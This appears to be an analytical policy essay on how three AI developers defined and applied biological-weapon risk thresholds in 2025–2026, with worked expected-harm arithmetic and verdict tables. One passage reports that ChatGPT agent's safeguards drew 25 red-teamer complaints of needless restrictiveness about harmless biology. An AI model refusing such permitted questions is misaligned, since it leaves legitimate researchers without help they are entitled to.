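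But the companies' decisions in 2025 suggest that the wording of the thresholds explains little of the difference. From May to August, they reached much the same verdict under three differently worded thresholds. OpenAI also used the same definition in April, when it judged o3 to be below High, and in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High on similar scores.

### What Google DeepMind changed in September

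The September rewrite is a better candidate, because a different verdict followed it.

In February, Google DeepMind's threshold concerned what an attacker could do with the model. A model reached it by giving help that led to a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". Since September the threshold has concerned how much harm would follow. One natural way to write "additional expected harm" is

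additional expected harm = *N* × Δ*p* × *H*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, Δ*p* is the rise in each attempt's chance of success, and *H* is the harm done by one successful attack. Under the February wording, the number of people who might try was irrelevant.

The model in the example raised the chance of success by 0.005. If two groups a year make an attempt and a successful attack kills 10,000 people, the model adds 100 expected deaths a year. If a successful attack instead starts a pandemic that kills a million, the model adds 10,000. With a threshold of 1,000 deaths a year, taken from the lower end of OpenAI's "thousands", the model is far below the threshold in the first case and far above it in the second, though its abilities are identical. A developer could also move a model below the threshold by concluding that fewer people would try.

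Google DeepMind publishes none of these quantities. For Gemini 3 Pro, it built its scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own specialists' judgement. It called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because historical and empirical data are scarce, and it uses them as a rough guide to which scenarios matter most.

The phrase could also mean that any additional expected harm counts, provided the attack would be severe. That would be an extremely low threshold, since almost any useful model adds some expected harm. The company evidently doesn't read it that way, because it found that Gemini 3 Pro could save attackers time and still judged the model to be below the threshold.

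#### Better calibration

There is a good case for the change. The February framework described its levels as deliberately conservative, a remark the September version leaves out. Levels set low on purpose trigger alerts early, and Deep Think's alert may have been an early one. If good answers about individual steps rarely lead to successful attacks, a threshold based on harm will identify dangerous models better than one based on ability.

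Flynn and colleagues defend the new definitions as a way of responding to risks in proportion to their severity. They add that the company still applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL). If the company had only wanted to avoid reaching its own threshold, it would have had no reason to extend the threshold to medium-resourced attackers.

#### A moved line

A suspicious reader would point out that Google DeepMind replaced the definition 52 days after publishing Deep Think's alert on 1 August. Outsiders will find the new wording harder to dispute, because it depends on estimates they can't see.

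The rewrite also removed numbers in other domains. In cybersecurity, the company dropped the tenfold cost reduction. For models that speed up AI research, the February version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while the September version mentions only a substantial acceleration "from historical rates". Because the revision covered so many domains, it was probably not just a response to one awkward result in biology, but it did make several thresholds harder to check.

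The company sets the alert threshold a margin *g* below the CCL, so raising the CCL without changing *g* raises the alert threshold by the same amount. A new model can then fall below the alert threshold even if it is as capable as an older model that reached it.

#### What the published verdicts can show

To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the definition, Google DeepMind would have to give a verdict for each model under each wording. It has published only two of the four with a clear label:

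| | February wording | September wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold reached; CCL not ruled out in August | No verdict labelled as such |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No verdict published | Neither alert threshold nor CCL reached |

The later decision that Deep Think had not met the CCL belongs in the top row, but the company doesn't say which column.

The model and the definition changed together, so it isn't clear from these verdicts alone which change made the difference. Separate tests of Gemini 3 Pro give a partial answer. Outside testers, using their own methods, had found the model of little use to people with less technical training. Based on those findings, it would be unlikely to "significantly assist" a low-resourced attacker, so it would probably have been below the CCL under the February wording too.

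The alert threshold is different, because Google DeepMind itself linked that result to the updated framework. The update most likely changed when the alert threshold is reached and had less effect on whether the CCL was judged to be reached. If so, both readings are partly right.

### Swapping the definitions

Another way to test the explanation is to apply each definition to the same evidence. The table does this for the published findings on Claude Opus 4 and Deep Think. Only two entries are the companies' own verdicts, and the rest are inferences.

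| Definition applied | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Cannot rule out; treated as crossed (Anthropic's verdict) | Cannot rule out; treated as crossed |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Treated as High, without definitive evidence | Probably treated as High, without definitive evidence |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Early warning reached; cannot rule out the CCL | Early warning reached; cannot rule out the CCL (Google DeepMind's verdict in August) |
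| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Depends on the harm estimates | Depends on the harm estimates |

Anthropic's policy requires "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills" before the company treats a model as below the threshold. The evidence must include tests without safeguards and an informal forecast of how far scores will rise before the next full assessment. Otherwise, Anthropic acts as though the model has crossed the threshold. The company expects that it may be unable to rule out the risk for a substantial period, even while its models are "not demonstrably close" to the threshold.

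Google DeepMind had no such evidence about Deep Think in August. Its experts estimated substantial uplift in some parts of the process, and under the wording "obtaining, producing, or deploying", uplift in one part can be enough. Anthropic would have applied ASL-3 safeguards to Deep Think.

**OpenAI's definition.** OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High without any trial of people using the unprotected model. A trial of that kind found uplift for Opus 4, so OpenAI would have had more reason to label that model High. Deep Think's results were closer to ChatGPT agent's, with experts impressed by parts of the help but not by the help as a whole.

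If "enables" means that the novice succeeds, neither model clearly crossed the threshold, because there were critical failures in Anthropic's trial and gaps in Deep Think's answers. The entry for Deep Think is also less certain than the one for Opus 4. OpenAI could have left Deep Think below High if it had been as lenient as it was with o3 in April.

**Google DeepMind's February definition.** Under this definition, Google DeepMind would have had at least as much reason for concern about Opus 4 as about Deep Think. Deloitte's testers had much the same worry about Opus 4 as the one that set off Deep Think's alert, and Anthropic had also measured uplift in a trial. But the critical failures would have stopped Google DeepMind from concluding that Opus 4 had reached the CCL, just as the incomplete answers did for Deep Think.

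**Google DeepMind's September definition.** This is the only one of the four that could change the verdicts, and the laboratory trial shows how. For a set of models that included Opus 4, Hong and colleagues' best estimate was that a novice's chance of success rose 1.4-fold, and they could not exclude 2.62. Keep the invented attackers from the earlier example, with a 0.1% chance of success and two attempts a year, and suppose that the multiplier applies to the whole attack. The model then adds this many expected deaths a year:

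| Deaths in a successful attack | If models multiply success by 1.4 | If they multiply it by 2.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | About 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 3,240 |

If the threshold is again 1,000, someone considering the smaller attack can rule out the threshold because even the high estimate is far below it, but someone considering a pandemic can't, because the high estimate is more than three times the threshold. Anthropic focuses mainly on the most consequential biological risks, such as pandemics, so it could easily have adopted Google DeepMind's September wording in May and still written that it could not rule out the threshold.

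For Deep Think, there is no multiplier to put into the formula, only the experts' opinion that uplift was substantial in places. Whether that uplift adds severe expected harm depends on whether the attacker would have failed at the remaining stages anyway.

The wording of the definitions therefore explains almost none of the difference between the developers' conclusions in the summer, because swapping the definitions would have left those conclusions much the same. It may explain part of the difference in November, but even then, reaching "ruled out" under the September definition requires judging which attacks to consider and how likely they are.

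### The policies of 2026

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both revised their thresholds again in 2026. Anthropic calls version 3.0 of its policy, effective on 24 February, a comprehensive rewrite. The new version introduced Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. Anthropic now estimates risk as well as testing capability, which brings its method closer to the one Google DeepMind adopted in September 2025.

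In April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, the power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Google DeepMind says only that it may involve outsiders, including governments, where appropriate. Outside review matters more when a verdict depends on estimates of harm, because readers can't check an unpublished guess about the number of attackers the way they can compare test scores.

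Anthropic's new policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training, so it largely continues the threshold that led to ASL-3 in 2025. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic reworded it in May 2026 with version 3.3 of the policy. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the new one, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

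That looks like a higher bar, since strong results on separate steps would no longer be enough. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. In its list of updates, Anthropic wrote that the new version "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The change is open to the same suspicion as Google DeepMind's, and Anthropic can defend it in much the same way. But the change does not affect CB-1, the level closest to the one in dispute in 2025.

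Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, kept the wording of the biological CCL and added the tracked capability level below it. Google DeepMind must assess the remaining risk of a model that reaches the tracked level, and must also prepare a safety case for one that reaches the CCL. The framework raised the recommended security for models at the CCL to include protection against insiders.

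The tracked level covers attacks that do significant but not severe harm, so it does not restore the lower line that Deep Think reached in August 2025. Deep Think's alert was about partial help towards a mass casualty event. A model could give a lot of partial help with a pandemic without making smaller attacks more likely, and the reverse is also possible.

The company also now describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than CCLs, which suggests that the margin *g* is small. It sets these thresholds only for CCLs, so a model could reach the tracked level without a formal warning.

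OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. In September 2026 it assigned that level to GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity. In biology, however, it was still using the High label in 2026, when it reported that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had met the High threshold. Under the April 2025 wording, Critical in biology means that a model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process for a threat without human involvement.

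| Developer | Lower level | Upper level | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | CB-1: known weapons, people with basic training | CB-2: novel weapons | How new the weapon is and how much expertise the model replaces |
| OpenAI, April 2025 wording | High: known threats, novices | Critical: novel threats developed by experts, or work with no human involved | How new the threat is, who uses the model and how much it does alone |
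| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Tracked level: significant harm | CCL: severe harm | How much harm would follow |

The revisions brought the policies closer in form, since all three now have two biological levels. Anthropic's levels also resemble OpenAI's in substance, while Google DeepMind divides the risk differently. None of the companies has specified in numbers how much help a model may give.

If a new model gave novices significant help in making a known pathogen, Anthropic would place it at CB-1 and OpenAI at High, no matter how few people seemed likely to misuse it. Google DeepMind could place the same model below both of its levels if it expected almost nobody to misuse it.

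## Do caution and incentives explain the difference?

Two companies can agree on the evidence and on the wording of a threshold and still disagree about what to do when they are unsure. One may think a 30% chance of danger is reason enough to act, while the other may want to be surer first. OpenAI's attitude to uncertainty, and the consequences each verdict would have had for it at the time, could explain why it judged o3 and ChatGPT agent differently and why it wanted much stronger proof in cybersecurity than in biology. The other explanations do not easily account for these two differences.

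### When safeguards are worth their cost

Let *p* be the probability that a model is over the threshold, *H* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. A developer that weighs harm against cost should apply them when

*p* × *H* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / *H*

Suppose two developers study the same test results and both put *p* at 0.3. Safeguards would prevent a harm of 100, so their expected benefit is 0.3 × 100 = 30. The first developer's safeguards cost 20, a cost-to-harm ratio of 0.2. Because the expected benefit exceeds the cost, it applies them and announces that it is treating the model as over the threshold. The second developer's safeguards cost 50, a ratio of 0.5. This is more than the expected benefit, so it announces that the model falls short of the threshold.

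The two developers agree completely about the model. The second may lose more customers when filters block their questions, or it may face the same cost of 20 but think the preventable harm is only 40, which also gives a ratio of 0.5. Outsiders who see only the verdicts can't tell which explanation is correct.

Realistic ratios are probably much lower than either of these if the threat is a serious one. Take damage of $200 billion, near the bottom of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Suppose that an unprotected model over the threshold adds a 1% chance of such an attack each year, and that safeguards would stop 80% of those attacks. Then

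*H* = 0.01 × 0.8 × $200 billion = $1.6 billion a year

Safeguards costing $50 million a year would be worth applying at any *p* above about 3%. For the ratio to reach 0.5, they would have to cost $800 million a year, about two-fifths of Claude's annual revenue when Opus 4 came out, which Perrigo put at $2 billion. But if the added chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, *H* falls to $16 million, and the $50 million safeguards wouldn't be worth applying even if the model were certainly over the threshold.

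People who know the field disagree about which case is closer to the truth. AI Lab Watch, usually a critic of lax standards, called biological and cyber misuse "relatively low-stakes" for models that a company can withdraw, because small-scale misuse will probably be noticed before large-scale misuse occurs. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disputes this reasoning for biology. He told Perrigo that most things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID killed millions. If the first serious misuse could cause a pandemic, there might be no smaller incident to warn of it.

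The rule so far assumes that the developer counts all the harm. A developer pays nearly the whole cost of its safeguards, but most of the damage from an attack would fall on other people. Suppose the safeguards cost 5, the harm is 100, and the developer counts only a tenth of it. With *p* at 0.3, the safeguards avoid an expected harm of 30, but the developer counts only 3, so it leaves them off. If announcing them also brings it praise worth 3, the total benefit to the developer is 6, which exceeds the cost, and it applies them. A cautious developer and a self-interested one can therefore reach the same decision.

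### Who has to prove what

A company can settle part of this calculation in advance by choosing a burden of proof. It can add safeguards unless it can rule out that the model is over the threshold, which means adding them whenever *p* is above, say, 5%. Or it can add them only once someone has shown that the model is over the threshold, which might require *p* to reach 95%. If *p* is 30%, the model gets safeguards under the first rule and none under the second.

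Under its policy, Anthropic treats a model as having crossed the threshold unless it can show that the model is far enough below it. It did this with Claude Opus 4, applying the safeguards before it had finished the assessment. It was less strict with Claude Sonnet 4, which it cleared despite virology scores in the range Anthropic itself considered inconclusive. The policy also lets Anthropic presume that smaller updates are safe. It repeats the full assessment only after six months of improvements in technique, after a performance gain at least as large as four times the training computation would produce, or when the officer in charge asks for one sooner.

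OpenAI's framework, by contrast, leans toward acting once a capability has been shown. It requires safeguards before release for models that "reach" High capability, and if the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds, its advisory group may recommend no further action. Work on safeguards starts earlier, once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold. OpenAI was stricter with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High without definitive evidence. For o3, and for cybersecurity throughout 2025, its approach was closer to waiting until the capability was shown.

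Google DeepMind's design falls between the two. An alert requires only a response plan, and the heavier requirements apply when a model reaches the Critical Capability Level (CCL). For Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Google DeepMind prepared a safety case as if the model had reached the CCL.

All three companies therefore put the burden of proof on showing safety in biology that summer, although only Anthropic's policy clearly required it. That weakens the idea that one company was much more cautious than the others.

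### Different labels, similar conduct

The table sets each biological verdict beside what the company did for users of the model.

| Model | Verdict | Blocking dangerous answers | Catching misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Cannot rule out; treated as crossed | Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Monitoring, bounties for reported jailbreaks, removal of persistent offenders |
| ChatGPT agent | Treated as crossed | Refusal training; two-stage monitor on all traffic | Automated and human review, bans, reports to police in extreme cases |
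| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early warning reached; cannot rule out the CCL | Filters, training and usage limits | Automated and human review, account closure |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Ruled out; early warning not reached | Kept as a precaution | Kept as a precaution |

The developers' labels ranged from "treated as crossed" to "ruled out", but their actions differed less. All four models came with biological safeguards, so a user who asked any of them for help with a pathogen would have met some kind of barrier.

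The two companies that treated their models as over the threshold used different safeguards, though, and a working virologist would have noticed the difference. Anthropic narrowly targeted long chains of weapons-related help and "universal" jailbreaks, which get past the protections repeatedly. It did not try to stop every jailbreak or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent never to give detailed, actionable help on a wider range of research that could be used for good or harm.

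The labels had more effect on other releases. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 without the ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, because each company had judged the model to be below its threshold.

Google DeepMind's change of verdict in November doesn't look like a loss of caution as the decision rule defines it. A company that had become less worried, or more concerned about cost, would have had reason to remove the safeguards, and Google DeepMind kept them. It may still have been cautious and changed only its description of the risk. But keeping filters that are already built is easy to justify even at a low *p*, because the company pays only to run them. A "ruled out" verdict also lets the company remove the safeguards later without breaking its own policy.

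### What a declaration cost

An unexpected declaration would have been very expensive for Anthropic. The company expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5–10% of its employees. If it found that a model needed ASL-3 and couldn't provide it, it would have to use stopgap measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also have to pause training comparable models until the security standard was in place. Anthropic thought the harshest of these steps would rarely be necessary.

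Anthropic had avoided that situation by May 2025 because it had been preparing since the launch of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some of the spending brought other benefits. For example, to limit how fast data can leave its systems, Anthropic had to learn where its data was going, which helped it detect intruders.

The main drawback of OpenAI's caution was that it blocked some safe questions. OpenAI accepted this when it tuned its monitors to catch as much dangerous content as possible. Specialists hired to attack the system made 179 submissions, and 25 were complaints that the model was needlessly restrictive about harmless biology. Later launches required less work because safeguards can often be reused.

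It is harder to see how much security work the High classification added. OpenAI's framework requires a High standard of security for a High model, but in the ChatGPT agent system card the company describes its protections for the weights only briefly and doesn't say whether they meet that standard.

Precautions probably burdened Google DeepMind least, because its security already met the level recommended for the biology CCL. Deep Think scored 9.9% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of following instructions while remaining safe, where Google DeepMind counts needless refusals as failures. But the test covers all kinds of content, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of the biological filters.

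Preparing safeguards changes the decision rule. Suppose that running the safeguards costs 10, that delaying a release to build them costs another 40, and that *H* is 100. The ratio of cost to *H* is then 0.5 before the safeguards are ready and 0.1 afterwards. A developer with *p* at 0.3 would clear a model before the safeguards are ready and treat an identical model as over the threshold afterwards. OpenAI's decisions on o3 in April and ChatGPT agent in July fit this pattern, although the company gave a different reason.

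### Reasons to declare and reasons not to

The clearest reward for declaring that a model might be dangerous is praise, such as Teran's for OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT agent. A company that claims its model might help build a weapon also advertises how capable the model is, which gives sceptics a reason to discount the claim. A company that has already built strong safeguards also gains if its rivals have to build them too. Anthropic says it would like the whole industry to adopt its safeguards and that its policy might inform regulators.

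Anthropic describes this as a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have the best safety systems. It also argues that the policy gives it an economic reason to prepare, since it would lose customers if it couldn't release a new model. On this view, incentives make caution practical, and a commercial motive doesn't discredit the decision. The argument works only if the company would hold a model back. As Perrigo pointed out, these policies are voluntary, each company judges its own compliance, and the only outside penalty for breaking a policy is damage to the company's reputation.

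Habit is another reason. Once staff know how to run the safeguards, they can apply them to the next model with little thought, while dropping them requires someone to argue that removing them is safe. Habit seems to be part of why OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, though the main reason was to prepare for later models.

Liability could give a company a reason to write "cannot rule out" or a reason to avoid it. After an attack, a company that had written those words and added safeguards could show that it had taken care, but the words would also show that it had known about the danger. None of the three companies gave liability as a reason for its verdict.

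The main reasons not to declare are commercial. While Anthropic was finishing its safeguards, Kaplan told Perrigo, "We really don't want to impact customers." The company kept its filters narrow partly because broad ones would make Claude less useful than its rivals. Its policy is also to choose the stopgap safeguards that change the customer's experience least, provided they are safe enough.

Competition appears most plainly in OpenAI's framework. If a rival releases a model with High capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. Critics can reasonably see this as permission to follow the least careful company. OpenAI may make the change only if it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, the company announces it, and OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. OpenAI argues that safeguards on one model prevent less harm when an attacker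 can use another. In the decision rule, the rival's release lowers *H*.

OpenAI announced no such change for ChatGPT agent, though xAI had released Grok 4 earlier that month. Competition evidently didn't stop OpenAI from making a declaration, but the episode is a weak test of the clause because xAI didn't publish Grok 4's biology scores until August.

A company can also make a declaration less burdensome by deciding for itself what the declaration requires. AI Lab Watch found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for OpenAI's safeguards against misuse. If the requirement is vague, a company can be praised for declaring without knowing or showing that it has done enough. An outside review of the 2026 version of Google DeepMind's policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praised its stronger security but criticized its continued reliance on internal judgement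 with limited external accountability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the companies intend to explore oversight by boards or third parties, which is a weaker commitment than submitting to it.

### What the new disclosure rules changed

Two sets of rules arrived while the three companies were making these decisions. In July 2025 the European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. All three companies signed it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law at the end of September and took effect in January 2026.

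New legal duties cannot explain most of the summer's decisions, which were made before those duties took effect. Anthropic announced its verdict in May, before the EU's Code of Practice was final. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and one day after Google DeepMind released Deep Think. By November those duties applied to Gemini 3 Pro, but California's SB 53 was not yet in force.

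METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that developers could use to meet both sets of rules, although METR cautions that it may not comply fully. Under the Code, a developer must define levels of risk, including at least one that its models haven't reached, and describe the safeguards for each. It must also explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, estimate when its models will reach the higher levels, and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market.

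A company therefore had to justify a "ruled out" verdict as well as a "cannot rule out" one, which companies had not always done under the voluntary policies. But the full justification goes to the regulator, and the public may get only a summary. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. It forbids materially false statements about those risks but lets companies redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish.

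Neither set of rules specifies how much biological uplift is too much, so companies can reach different verdicts and still comply. The Code may even give companies an incentive to report that little has changed. In METR's template, a developer gives outside evaluators access to its most capable models unless it can show that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, so a company can avoid extra work by finding that its new model resembles the old one.

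The rules have not put all of a company's reasoning in one place either. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says it will address legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents. The European rules also did not lead Google DeepMind to publish more than a sentence on why it had changed its mind about Deep Think.

### Telling caution from incentive

If convenience drove the verdicts, companies would tend to clear models when they had no safeguards ready and declare when they did. Nine of the models released in 2025 can be sorted this way:

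| | Treated as possibly over the threshold | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards ready | Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Safeguards not ready or not possible | None | Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3, gpt-oss |

The incentive explanation predicts the empty cell, but the cell could easily be empty by chance. If the five clearances had been spread at random over the nine models, the chance that all three models in the bottom row were cleared would be 10 in 84, or about 12%. The bottom row also includes the two oldest models, and earlier models were generally less capable. A cautious company that prepares safeguards as its models approach the threshold would produce the same table.

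A better test would be whether a company declares a dangerous capability even when doing so hurts its business. If Anthropic had held Claude Opus 4 back for three months because its filters weren't ready, it would have shown that it put a high value on preventing the harm. None of the three companies reported delaying a release in 2025 because of a finding about biological risk. Preparing in advance is good for safety, but it also meant that outsiders couldn't see how much the companies were willing to give up.

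Google DeepMind provided a weak version of this test when it kept its safeguards after clearing Gemini 3 Pro. The safeguards made the model somewhat less convenient for users, and the verdict did not require them. How much this counts as evidence depends on what the filters cost to run, which the company has not published.

It would help more if companies published their estimates of *p* along with their verdicts. Readers could then see whether two verdicts differed because of the evidence or because the companies act at different probabilities. No company did this in 2025, not even Anthropic, which had modelled the risk.

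Internal records could show whether the readiness of safeguards influenced the verdicts. Before a release, Anthropic sends its capability report, with comments from internal and external reviewers, to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI keeps a record of its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. If the companies published dated versions of these documents, outsiders could compare what reviewers thought of o3 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 with how far the safeguards had progressed at the time.
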